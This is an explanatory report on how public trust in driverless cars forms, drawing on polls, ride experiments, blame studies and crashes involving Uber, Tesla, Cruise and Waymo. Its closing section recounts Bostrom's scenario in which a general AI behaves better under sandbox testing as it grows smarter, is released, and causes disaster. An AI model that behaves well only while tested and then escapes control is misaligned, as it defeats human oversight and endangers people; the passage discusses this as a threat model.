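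In a 2017 Pew poll that Shariff and colleagues cite, 42% of those unwilling to ride in a self-driving car gave lack of trust as a reason, 30% gave safety, and only 9% gave enjoyment of driving. So a promise of perfect safety may fail to persuade people partly because they doubt whoever makes it.

### Jobs and other objections

KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* describes an analysis of answers from 4,631 American adults. About 85% expected driverless cars to eliminate jobs, 46% expected them to widen the gap between rich and poor, and 6% expected them to narrow it. More than 62% would probably or definitely not want to ride in one.

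Worry about jobs doesn't always stop people from riding, though. If 85% expect job losses and about 62% are unwilling to ride, then at least 23% of respondents expect job losses but are not unwilling to ride. People with more education or higher incomes were both more willing to ride and more likely to think the cars could harm jobs and equality. Their objection seems to be about the cars' effects on society rather than the trip itself.

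Such objections affect whether a city permits driverless taxis more than whether a particular person takes one. Walker Smith and Wansley note that critics also expect the taxis to increase congestion, draw passengers away from public transport and put everyone under surveillance. Molla reports in *Poll* that 43% of 8,000 American voters surveyed by the Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report in May 2025 thought driverless taxis should be illegal. A slightly lower crash rate is unlikely to persuade people who want a ban.

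Shariff and colleagues conclude that companies may be wrong to advertise safety above all else. The common promise to eliminate 94% of road deaths assumes that self-driving cars would prevent every crash involving human error and cause no new kinds of crash. Such promises can also make a failure seem like a betrayal. In an earlier experiment they describe, people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm, even though the second was safer overall.

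They suggest that convenience may be more persuasive than safety. An American motorist's lifetime chance of dying in a crash is about 1 in 572, and most people believe their own risk is lower. But the average commuter spends about 52 minutes a day travelling to and from work, and would notice on the first morning if the car did the driving.

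## Does riding in driverless cars, or living among them, raise trust?

A first ride in a driverless taxi usually raises trust a little, and most of the rise seems to come at once. But so few people have ridden in one that this barely affects national polls, and those who have were probably keener than others to begin with. Among cities with driverless taxis, only San Francisco has seen a clear rise in support. The rise was large, but two polls 22 months apart can't show whether it was sudden.

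### Riders and everyone else

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car. Batur and Pendyala, of Arizona State University, report answers to a similar question in *America meets the self-driving car*. Their data come from the Transportation Heartbeat of America survey of 8,567 adults in February and March.

| | Pew | Heartbeat |
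|---|---|---|
| Have ridden in a driverless car | 5% | 7% |
| Comfortable, among those who have ridden | 40% | 72% |
| Comfortable, among those who haven't | 5% | 21% |
| Comfortable, among all adults | 7% | 25% |

The two surveys' results are similar when counted the same way. Pew's figures in the table include only people who would be extremely or very comfortable, while the Heartbeat figures also include those who would be somewhat comfortable. Adding the 16% of Pew's respondents who chose "somewhat" brings its total to 23%, close to the Heartbeat's 25%. Most of Pew's respondents (71%) said they would be uncomfortable.

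Riding does not seem to reduce people's wish for control. Three-quarters of adults in the Heartbeat survey wanted to be able to take over if something went wrong, and the same share wanted communities to have a say in how transport uses AI. Riders were as likely to want both as people who had never ridden. If 72% of riders are comfortable riding alone and about 75% want to be able to take over, at least 47% must be comfortable riding alone while also wanting manual control, which driverless taxis don't give passengers.

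The small number of riders keeps the national figures low. With Pew's numbers, the share of all adults who are extremely or very comfortable is

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 5% ≈ 7%.

If 30% of adults had ridden, and riding had caused the whole gap between the two groups, it would be

0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 5% = 15.5%.

Even if every adult had ridden, the figure would be only 40%. If another 5% of adults took their first ride each year, it would rise by less than two percentage points a year.

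### Willing people ride first

Those projections are probably too high because the first people to try driverless cars, like the first to try driver assistance, tend to like the technology already. J.D. Power described riders in its 2023 study of driverless taxis as "new-tech adopters". The Heartbeat survey shows that such people are unusual.

| Group | Have ridden | Comparison group | Have ridden |
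|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10.2% | Women | 4.1% |
| Aged 25–44 | 12.8% | Aged 65 and over | 1.1% |
| Graduate degree | 18.1% | Some college or associate degree | 3.1% |
| Highest-income households | 12.6% | Lowest-income households | 3.4% |

Self-selection alone could produce the Heartbeat gap. Suppose that 246 of every 1,000 adults were comfortable with driverless cars before anyone had ridden in one. If 50 of them and 20 of the other 754 took a ride, and nobody changed their mind, 71% of riders would be comfortable, compared with 21% of everyone else. This would require comfortable people to be about eight times as likely as others to take a ride. That is a large ratio, but people with graduate degrees are nearly six times as likely to have ridden as people with some college education.

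Riders were also about three times as likely as others to feel comfortable walking or cycling near a driverless car. Much of that difference probably existed before the ride, because a passenger can see the car stop for pedestrians but doesn't learn much about how it feels to step out in front of it.

### What a first ride does

A better test is to measure the same people's trust before and after they ride. *An Exploration of Users' Trust in and Willingness to Pay* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) did this with 30 people in Guangzhou, China, who had never been in a self-driving car. Each took a 40-minute trip across the city in a driverless taxi run by the company Pony.ai, with two experimenters on board. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust rose by 0.74 points (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 1.13). Willingness to use and pay for such taxis rose by 0.69 points among the 20 men but did not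 rise significantly among the 10 women. The study did not detect more trust among drivers who had used driver assistance than among those who hadn't, but with only 20 drivers it could easily have missed a difference.

For *Effect of Riding Experience and HMI on Users' Trust and Riding Comfort*, Xie, Wang and He (2025) gave 16 first-time riders two trips each, at least three days apart, and used the same trust questionnaire.

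| When the riders answered | Trust compared with before the first ride |
|---|---|
| After the first ride | +0.55 |
| Before the second ride | +0.38 |
| After the second ride | +0.59 |

Trust rose during the first half-hour trip, and most of the gain lasted until the second. The second trip added about 0.2 points, which could be chance. The rise during the first trip is the closest thing in the evidence to an abrupt rise in trust in driverless cars, but it was less than a tenth of the width of the scale. Sixteen people are also too few to rule out a slower rise that continues over many rides.

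The questionnaire may exaggerate the effect. Before the ride, participants rated "I would feel safe in the autonomous vehicle", and afterwards they rated "I felt safe in the autonomous vehicle". Four of the six statements changed from a prediction to a memory like this. Every trip went smoothly, so a rider could truthfully give a higher score afterwards without expecting the next trip to go as well. Neither study had a comparison group that answered twice without riding, and some participants may have given the answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

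Xie and colleagues experimentally varied only whether passengers could see the car's planned path, covering that part of the screen on half of the trips. Seeing the path made no detectable difference to trust, but participants may hardly have looked at it, because they were watching documentaries and their pay depended partly on answering questions about them. The result is therefore only weak evidence that watching the system plan its moves does little to persuade people.

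Trust also rose in studies of other automated journeys. In *Acceptance and Trust* (2023), people drove for the first time, in real traffic, an automated car already approved for public roads. Their average trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12, a large effect (effect size 1.13). In *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults' Autonomic Arousal*, older people's trust rose from 7.11 to 9.22 out of 10 over a series of automated journeys, and it was still 9.16 after an unexpected stop.

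These experiments allow a rough guess at how much of the gap between riders and others comes from riding. Suppose that trust among people who have never ridden follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, similar to the 1.08 in *Acceptance and Trust* before the drive, and that the 21% who are comfortable are those with the highest trust. If a ride raised everyone's trust by 0.74 points, the comfortable share would rise from 21% to about 47%. That would explain 26 of the 51 percentage points in the Heartbeat survey's gap, or about half. The estimate applies a result from young volunteers in Guangzhou to American adults, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

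A taxi company could get a far better answer by holding a lottery for free rides among people who had never ridden in a driverless car. It would survey the winners and losers a few months later and count every winner, whether or not they took the ride. Leaving out those who turned it down would bring back the original problem, because they are probably the most distrustful.

Regular users remember their trust growing more slowly than the two-ride study suggests. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 people who used driverless taxis. One said they gradually felt more at ease as the problems they had expected didn't occur. Trust fell in bad weather and on complicated roads. It also came partly from the government rather than the ride itself, since some participants trusted the taxis more because testing had begun in limited areas with safety staff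 on board.

### Meeting driverless cars on the street

Most people in a city with driverless taxis meet them as pedestrians, cyclists or other drivers. J.D. Power (2024) found that 76% of riders were confident about riding in a fully self-driving vehicle, compared with 34% of non-riders in cities with driverless taxis and 20% of non-riders overall. The study had 3,773 respondents, 773 of them from cities with the taxis, according to EVMagz. Even if only 100 of those 773 were non-riders, chance would be unlikely to produce a gap of more than about nine points, so the 14-point gap between the two non-rider figures is probably real.

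That gap is hard to explain by who chooses to ride. In cities with the taxis, many enthusiasts have already ridden, so they no longer count as non-riders, which should leave the remaining non-riders less confident than those elsewhere. But companies start in cities where they expect to find customers and friendly officials, and people there may have been more confident before the taxis arrived.

For *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis*, Chang, Yi and colleagues (2025) had 33 people in China spend 20 minutes repeatedly crossing a road without traffic lights in front of self-driving taxis, which always slowed down or stopped for them. Participants' trust in the cars rose, and it was higher among those who felt safe crossing. However, the researchers asked about feeling safe only after the crossings, so they can't tell whether people who already felt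 safe gained more trust or the successful crossings made people feel safe.

People who admitted to careless habits as pedestrians, such as crossing without checking the traffic, also trusted the cars more. Chang and colleagues suggest that these people had more chances to see the cars stop for them than people who always wait. If so, seeing a car drive well can raise pedestrians' trust too, but the relevant skill is stopping for people rather than staying in a lane.

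In Pittsburgh, where companies have tested self-driving cars for years, people who knew more about the technology trusted it more. *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bedekar, 2025) analysed a 2021 city survey of more than 1,200 pedestrians and cyclists. Among car owners, the average safety rating was 2.8 out of 5 for those not at all familiar with the technology, 3.5 for the somewhat familiar, 3.9 for the mostly familiar and 4.0 for the extremely familiar. But people who already like a technology may read more about it, and people can be familiar with self-driving cars without having encountered one. A model using respondents' backgrounds and circumstances also predicted individual ratings poorly, with a typical error of about 1.1 points, nearly as large as the gap between the most and least familiar car owners.

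### San Francisco, the one large rise

The best evidence for a rapid change in public opinion comes from San Francisco. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports two polls that asked the city's voters whether they supported letting driverless vehicles operate and carry passengers there.

| | September 2023 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 19% | 38% |
| Somewhat support | 25% | 29% |
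| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 13% |
| Strongly oppose | 35% | 16% |

Total support rose 23 points, from 44% to 67%, far more than any rise in acceptance in the national surveys. The 2025 poll had 802 respondents and a margin of error of 3.5 points. If the first poll was about as precise, a change of more than 5 points would be unlikely to be due to chance.

GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) calls the change uniquely "dramatic and rapid". GrowSF is a political group that wants the city to expand driverless taxis, as its post *Waymo robotaxis are safer than human drivers* (2025) shows, so it has a reason to present the result that way. The poll question looks fair, though, and the group used the same one both times. But two polls can't show whether support jumped in one month or rose by about a point every month.

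Riding in driverless cars probably can't explain the whole rise. Even if riding caused the entire 51-point gap in the Heartbeat survey, about 45% of San Francisco's voters would have had to take their first ride between the two polls to raise support by 23 points. If riding caused only half the gap, about 90% would have had to. The comparison is loose, because one survey measured comfort with the cars and the other measured support for allowing them, but it suggests that many people changed their minds without riding in one.

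Several things besides familiarity changed during those two years. In September 2023, voters were judging two companies, Waymo and Cruise, but by the second poll Cruise had stopped running its driverless taxis. The city's leaders had also become more welcoming. In 2025, the City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Welcomes Autonomous Vehicles To Market Street* presented Waymo's arrival on the main thoroughfare as part of downtown's recovery.

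GrowSF also asked supporters for their reasons. The most common answer, from 30%, was that the cars are safer than human drivers, and 16% said they are safer than ride-hailing. The service was dependable or efficient according to 18%, and 9% mentioned convenience. Those who mentioned safety might have read Waymo's crash figures or simply watched its cars wait at crossings, so their answers can't show whether measured safety or perceived competence won them over.

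The San Francisco Chronicle asked a different question in a poll of 1,077 voters reported in May 2026. According to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*, 42% considered self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. GrowSF's question offered no "mixed" answer, so the difference between its 67% and the Chronicle's 42% doesn't show that support fell. If the people with mixed feelings had split evenly, the result would have been about 62% to 38%, close to GrowSF's. A blackout in December 2025 had stalled more than 1,500 Waymo taxis, according to the county transport authority SFCTA, but the two polls' questions are too different to show how that affected support.

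Opinions in San Francisco also vary with politics. Among moderates, 54% were positive about the cars and 10% negative, while progressives were slightly more negative (30%) than positive (25%). Both groups live among the same taxis, so exposure alone doesn't determine what people think.

### Other American cities

No other American city has a comparable series of polls. Waymo's *Seeing is believing* reports that nearly three in four Phoenix residents supported self-driving cars on local roads when only 14% had been inside one, so at least about 55% supported the cars without having ridden in one. But Waymo ran the survey itself, and there is no earlier result to compare it with.

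Los Angeles shows that people can live among driverless taxis and still doubt them. The taxis opened to the general public there in November 2024. The USC Schaeffer Institute surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County between February and May 2026, and MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that only 9% considered the cars safe from crashes, the lowest rating of any form of transport in the survey. The IIHS study that found fewer crashes for Waymo's cars than for human drivers came out in late July, after the survey had ended. But only 12% felt safe in ride-hailing cars with human drivers, according to LAist, so a large part of the distrust is about travelling by car in Los Angeles in general.

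Answers about crime were more favourable. Among women, 21% considered driverless taxis safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for ride-hailing with a driver. Some women may therefore prefer a driverless taxi because it has no driver, regardless of how well it drives.

Only 5% of county residents had used a driverless taxi in the past year. The survey first asked about driverless taxis in 2026, so it can't show a trend. Pew found the same share of riders nationally, even though most Americans live far from any driverless taxi, which casts some doubt on the national figures. If some of Pew's "riders" were in a Tesla with a supervising driver, the 40% who were comfortable may not be a good measure of how a driverless ride affects trust.

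In June 2026, the group Safe Autonomous Vehicles Everywhere in the United States published a poll of three Texas cities. Fox 4 reports that 36% of people in Austin considered self-driving vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. Waymo has carried passengers in Austin longer than in the other two cities, so the results fit the idea that familiarity builds trust. But Austin is also a technology hub with many young graduates, who are the most comfortable with driverless cars everywhere.

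Austin, where Tesla's driverless taxi service began, also had the largest share of people who said Tesla should not operate it, at 73%, compared with 65% in Houston and 60% in Dallas. People who live among several companies' cars may learn to distinguish between the companies, so experience raises trust in one and lowers it in another. In all three cities, at least 80% wanted companies to report every collision to the government.

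### Wuhan and the price of a ride

Baidu has run driverless taxis on a large scale in Wuhan, China, since 2024. For *From Trial to Deployment*, Cai and Wang (2026) surveyed 336 people, 60% of whom had ridden in one. About 66% agreed that the taxis were safe, and 59% planned to use them regularly. These figures are much higher than American ones, but the researchers recruited many participants at the taxis' pick-up and drop-off points. Ride-hailing drivers, who compete with the taxis, mostly refused to take part.

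About 77% of respondents agreed that seeing the taxis in wide use increased their trust. Social influence of this kind could, in principle, make trust rise abruptly across a whole city. But the responses are self-reported, and the survey did not track opinions as the number of taxis grew.

Low fares may explain much of the taxis' popularity. Cai and Wang put them at roughly a third of ordinary taxi fares. Only 36% of respondents said they would keep using the taxis often if fares matched or slightly exceeded those of traditional taxis, while 34% disagreed. In Cai and Wang's statistical model, sensitivity to cost has the largest estimated effect on choosing a driverless taxi, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Still, the survey figures imply that at least 29% of respondents consider the taxis safe but didn't say they would keep using them often at ordinary fares.

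## What do crashes and visible failures do to trust?

Public trust in self-driving cars can fall within weeks. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018, the share of Americans who thought self-driving cars were less safe than human drivers rose by 14 points, and fear of riding in one had barely eased a year later. Few other crashes or failures have produced a visible change in poll results, sometimes because no pollster asked at the right time.

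### Algorithm aversion

People tend to lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested this in five forecasting experiments, reported in *Algorithm Aversion*.

In the first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers for a business school. They read details such as an applicant's test score and work experience, then predicted the applicant's eventual percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model also predicted each rank. In a practice round of 15 applicants, some participants saw only the model's forecasts, some made only their own, some did both, and some skipped the round. Everyone who took part in the practice round saw the right answer each time. All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for the next ten applicants. They earned a dollar for each of the chosen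 forecasts that was within five percentiles of the actual rank.

People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. In the practice round, the model's forecasts were off by an average of 23 percentiles and the participants' by 27. Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, but seeing their own larger errors didn't clearly lower their confidence in themselves. The same thing happened in a task where the model's errors were about half the size of people's.

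A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), found a partial remedy. In three experiments, people were considerably more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This held even when they could make only small adjustments. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, list a desire for agency among the causes of the aversion. Passengers in a driverless taxi lack the kind of control that drivers have with lane centring, where they can correct the car by nudging the wheel.

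In the forecasting experiments, the model was visibly wrong almost every time, while a passenger on a typical ride sees no mistake, so the small gains in trust after a first taxi ride don't contradict the experiments. Participants also risked a dollar rather than an injury. They learned the exact size of every error, whereas a passenger may not notice a near miss or may mistake a sensible stop for a fault. The comparison works best when a mistake is obvious, such as a taxi stuck across a junction, though many owners of Level 2 cars have seen their system fail and still use it.

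### Who gets the blame

A crash should damage trust in the technology more if people think the technology caused it. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues gave people stories about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup driver meant to correct the main driver's mistakes, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

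When only one driver made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame, whether human or machine. When the main driver headed for a pedestrian and the backup failed to intervene, the human got about 17 points more blame than the machine. In one study, a machine that was the main driver got a blame score of 57 if its backup was human and 68 if its backup was another machine, although it had done the same thing in both cases.

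The gap was smaller in other versions of the experiment, at 11 points when the stories looked like newspaper articles and only 2.6 points when YouGov put stories of that kind to a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. But *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2021) describes another experiment, led by Peng Liu, in which people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the human in a partly automated car. Having a human behind the wheel may protect the automation's reputation, but probably not reliably.

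When no human shares the blame, people tend to blame a machine more than they would a person. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, had 198 people in one study and 317 in another read about crashes caused by a human driver or by a machine making the same mistake. Overall, participants blamed the machine more. Judges seem to share this double standard. Rachlinski, in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that 967 trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving car than to a human driver for an identical accident, and rated identical injuries as more serious when a self-driving car was involved.

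Franklin and colleagues also varied how hard the driving was. In their second study, blame averaged 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in unfamiliar ones and 47 in complex ones. This fits the visible-competence hypothesis, because a mistake in a simple situation suggests that the driver lacks a basic skill. The amount of harm may matter less. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people divided the blame for crashes with pedestrians among five parties. Only the government received more blame for severe crashes than for mild ones.

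### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, and the person who takes the blame protects the technology's reputation in a similar way.

People seem to understand that a driver's attention tends to drift while a partly automated car drives well, but they still blame the driver for a crash. In an experiment described in TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants held the driver mainly responsible even though they recognised that the driver had become less able to avoid the crash. Science Focus' *Human drivers should not be responsible for accidents caused by autonomous vehicles* describes a similar result from a classroom,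 where about half of the students fault the driver instead of the company, even though the teacher tilts the case in her favour and includes hints about human attention spans.

### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The human backup driver was distracted and braked too late. *In Wake of Crashes, Public Confidence in Self-driving Cars Pulls a U-Turn* (The Truth About Cars, 2018) cites a report that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg but its software classified her as a false alarm. The crash therefore involved both a death and a failure at a basic task.

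The Uber crash also had a moral crumple zone, because prosecutors charged the backup driver but not Uber. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Blaming her didn't protect the technology, since Morning Consult's *Americans Less Trusting of Self-Driving Safety Following High-Profile Accidents* (2018) shows that trust fell. The company surveyed about 2,200 adults in each of two polls, one in mid-January and one from 29 March to 1 April.

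| Self-driving cars compared with human drivers | January 2018 | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Less safe | 36% | 50% |
| Safer | 33% | 27% |
| Equally safe, or no opinion | 31% | 23% |

With samples this large, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about 3 points. More than half of the rise in "less safe" is matched by a fall in the bottom row, so the crash may have persuaded more undecided people than enthusiasts.

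If the crash caused the whole change, opinion moved by 14 points in two weeks. An AAA survey found a 10-point rise in fear at about the same time. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) dates that survey to a few weeks after Herzberg's death. No national survey shows trust rising that fast.

The Uber crash may not be the only cause of the change between the two polls. On 23 March, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. By the time of the second poll, 60% of adults had heard at least something about the Uber crash and 40% about the Tesla one. A spokesman for a group that supports self-driving cars told Morning Consult that the public often lumps such cases together, although the Uber was a test vehicle and the Tesla was an ordinary car with driver assistance.

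The loss of trust lasted at least a year, since the share of people who told AAA they were afraid of self-driving cars had fallen by only two points by 2019. AAA later changed its method, so it is impossible to tell when the effect wore off. In Morning Consult's spring 2018 poll, 32% of people were favourable to self-driving cars, compared with only 20% in a Brookings poll later that year. But the unfavourable shares were almost equal, at 57% and 59%, so the difference may come from how the two pollsters handled undecided people.

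### Tesla's crashes

The first known fatal crash with Tesla's Autopilot, in May 2016, damaged trust much less. Neither the car nor its driver detected the white side of a lorry against a bright sky. Fortune (2016) reports that the consulting firm AlixPartners surveyed more than 1,500 Americans about two weeks after the news broke. Interest in self-driving cars had dropped by about three points in six weeks, a change small enough that it could be due to chance. Awareness of the technology rose by about ten points.

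Both the Tesla and the Uber car failed to brake for something directly ahead, and both crashes killed someone. One difference is that the man who died in the Tesla had chosen to use Autopilot, while Herzberg hadn't agreed to take part in Uber's testing. People may also have blamed his death on driver error. The 3-point and 14-point figures can't be compared directly because "interest" and "less safe than a human" are different questions.

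A carmaker's image can suffer after a crash that its automation did not cause. In April 2021 two men died in a Tesla in Texas, and police at first believed that nobody had been driving. YouGov's *Tesla’s Autopilot woes cause bad buzz* reports that Americans' net impression of the brand fell from 14.2 to 8.8 that month. Tesla's reputation score, which is based on whether people would be proud to work there, barely changed. Federal investigators later attributed the crash to a drunk, speeding driver rather than to Autopilot.

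More bad news doesn't always lower trust. In September 2021, Morning Consult told poll respondents about Tesla's crashes and the federal investigation into them. The share who trusted autonomous vehicles then rose by one point, well within the margin of error, according to Ohio State University's *Nearly Half the Public Thinks Autonomous Vehicles Are Less Safe*, which quotes the poll. Many respondents probably already knew about the crashes, and those most likely to lose trust because of them had probably done so before the poll.

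In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the blame for a Tesla crash to the driver, who admitted taking his eyes off the road, and 33% to Tesla, whose share of the damages came to about $243 million. The driver received most of the blame, as in the experiments by Awad and colleagues. No comparable polls from before and after the verdict show whether it changed anyone's trust.

### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

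On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. A human driver in the taxi's place might also have hit her, but most people would have known not to drive on with someone under the car.

Cruise's first public account described the collision but left out the dragging. The taxis kept running for three weeks, until California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's driverless permits and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise soon stopped its driverless service nationwide. In 2024 it admitted giving federal regulators a false report, and General Motors stopped funding the taxis.

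Cruise's concealment probably did more damage than the collision, since the DMV suspended its permits only after learning what the company had left out. But the DMV also concluded that the cars were unsafe, and what Cruise had hidden was the worst failure. If Cruise had disclosed everything on the first day, it might have lost its permits sooner, though perhaps not permanently.

The damage to the company is much clearer than any damage to public trust. The level of fear in AAA's surveys barely changed between early 2023 and 2024. In San Francisco, GrowSF polled voters in September 2023, the month before the crash, and support was 23 points higher by July 2025. Trust could still have fallen sharply for a few months, because nobody repeated either survey's question in the weeks after the crash. Voters may also have blamed Cruise rather than driverless taxis in general.

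### Waymo's failures without injuries

Waymo's most conspicuous failures have mostly hurt nobody. When a blackout hit San Francisco in December 2025, more than 1,500 of its taxis stalled, and some blocked junctions. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and that too many requests came in at once. The cars had failed in public at something people learn before their driving test. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) questions the value of a taxi being safer than a human on an average road if nobody knows what it will do in disorderly conditions.

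No pollster asked San Franciscans the same question shortly before and after the blackout. The closest evidence comes from YouGov's national polls of September 2025, before the blackout, and May 2026, after it. Opinion of the cars' safety improved between the two. The blackout may have lowered trust temporarily or only locally, but it didn't start a lasting national decline.

Waymo's recalls in 2026 also involved mistakes anyone can understand. In June the company recalled over 3,800 robotaxis (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Some had driven past ramp-closure signs into roadworks (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). It was the company's fourth safety recall in 28 months (WFTV, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue*).

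California's DMV has also barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its taxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry in a registry of AI incidents, three of the taxis had entered closed construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past a police car holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the construction-zone problem. YouGov's last comparable poll came before the June recall, so the effect of the freeway failures on trust has not been measured.

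### A harmless blunder or a blameless crash?

If people judge a car by how competent it looks, an obvious blunder that hurts nobody should reduce their trust more than a serious crash the car didn't cause, but the real cases aren't enough to establish whether it does.

| Case | Worst injury | What the car did wrong | Nearest polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Florida, 2016 | Driver killed | Missed a lorry | Interest down about 3 points |
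| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | Pedestrian killed | Failed to brake for her | "Less safe" up 14 points |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Pedestrian badly hurt | Dragged her after the collision | Fear down 2 points in a year |
| Waymo, blackout, 2025 | None reported | Stalled, some in junctions | "More deaths and injuries" down 8 points in eight months |
| Waymo, closed freeways, 2026 | None reported | Entered roadworks | None |
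| Waymo, Phoenix, November 2026 | Life-threatening | Nothing known | None |

In the Phoenix case, a speeding car hit a Waymo taxi that had stopped at a junction and pushed it into a second Waymo. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* reports that three people went to hospital and that the speeding driver was apparently the most seriously hurt. As far as anyone knows, the Waymo taxis did nothing wrong. No poll covers this crash or any other of its kind.

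The closest experiment suggests that collisions reduce trust more. In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues had 171 British adults read nine stories about a vehicle, driven by either a human or a computer, that would not cross solid white lines. In the urgent stories, the vehicle might brake in its lane when someone stepped into the road. In the calmer ones, it might wait behind a cyclist. Half of the participants read versions that ended well, and the other half read versions that ended badly, with anything from a traffic jam to a collision.

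Bad endings lowered trust more in the urgent stories than in the calm ones. Yet readers mostly blamed the other person involved, such as the pedestrian, more than the vehicle, especially in the urgent stories. A collision that was largely someone else's fault therefore seems to have lowered trust more than a delay did. The vehicle was still partly to blame, because readers were told it could have avoided the pedestrian by crossing the lines. Waiting behind a cyclist is also a much milder failure than blocking a junction in a blackout.

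Harmless failures could still damage trust more in total than crashes do, because far more people see them in person. Waymo's staff help with about 4% of rides, or 40,000 per million. At the company's rate of 0.7 injury crashes per million miles and 4.25 miles per ride, a million rides produce about three injury crashes. Most requests for help probably go unnoticed, but if even one in a hundred involved a visibly stuck car, there would be more than 100 stuck cars for every injury crash. But a crash can reach millions of people through the news, as the one in Tempe did.

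It can also be hard to tell whether a crash was the car's fault. Koopman, in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, imagines a robotaxi that brakes harder than human drivers expect, so they keep running into it. The other driver might be legally at fault each time, even if the taxi's passengers were twice as likely to get hurt. Passengers who noticed the braking would have good reason to trust the taxi less.

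### What restores trust

Trust usually recovers more slowly than it falls, as it did among the operators of the simulated pasteurization plant. Good outcomes seem to raise trust even when people only read about them. Zhang and colleagues found that general trust in self-driving cars rose among people who read nine stories about an automated car, all of which ended well.

The evidence on disclosure and explanation is weaker. *Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes* (Testa, Ciacci and colleagues) compared Cruise's posts on X after its accident with the public's replies. It drew on a theory of crisis communication in which apology and compensation work better than denial or excuses if the public holds the company responsible. Replies were more positive when Cruise's message suited the stage of the crisis and how responsible people held the company, though this didn't save Cruise. The study can't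 show that the messages caused the better mood, and people who reply to a company on X are a poor sample of the public.

In the Texas poll of June 2026, at least 80% of people in each city wanted companies to report every collision. The poll doesn't show that this openness would make people trust the cars more. Frequent reports of minor collisions might alarm people who would not otherwise have heard about them. Giving people some control has better experimental support, because people in forecasting experiments went back to an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust it slightly. A stop button in a self-driving taxi might have a similar effect, although the experiments didn't test anything like it.

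An explanation also has to be followed by a repair that works. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses, and said every car had received the fix by 17 November. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after that date. On 6 November 2026, the regulator began investigating whether the repair had worked.

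## Does the case of cars show how people will come to trust other AI systems?

Cars are probably a better guide to how people will supervise other AI systems than to how much they will trust them. People who like AI in general tend to rate AI driving more highly, but there is little evidence that good driving by AI makes people trust it for other tasks. Writers on AI have still drawn broad but conflicting lessons from cars.

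### Bostrom's scenario

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes an imagined future in which AI runs trains, cars, household robots and military vehicles. It mostly works well, but occasionally something terrible happens, such as a driverless lorry crashing into oncoming traffic. Investigators blame errors of judgement by the AI. Some people call for tighter regulation and others for smarter systems. As the systems get smarter, accidents become rarer, and people conclude that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is." Researchers then test a much more general AI in a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do no harm. It behaves better as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out, which leads to disaster.

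In this story people learn from the fall in accidents, not from the accidents themselves, and what they learn about cars is true. They go wrong by extending it:

1. Among the AI systems in use so far, the smarter ones have had fewer accidents.
2. So making an AI system smarter makes it safer.
3. So a general AI that is smarter than any before it will be safer still.

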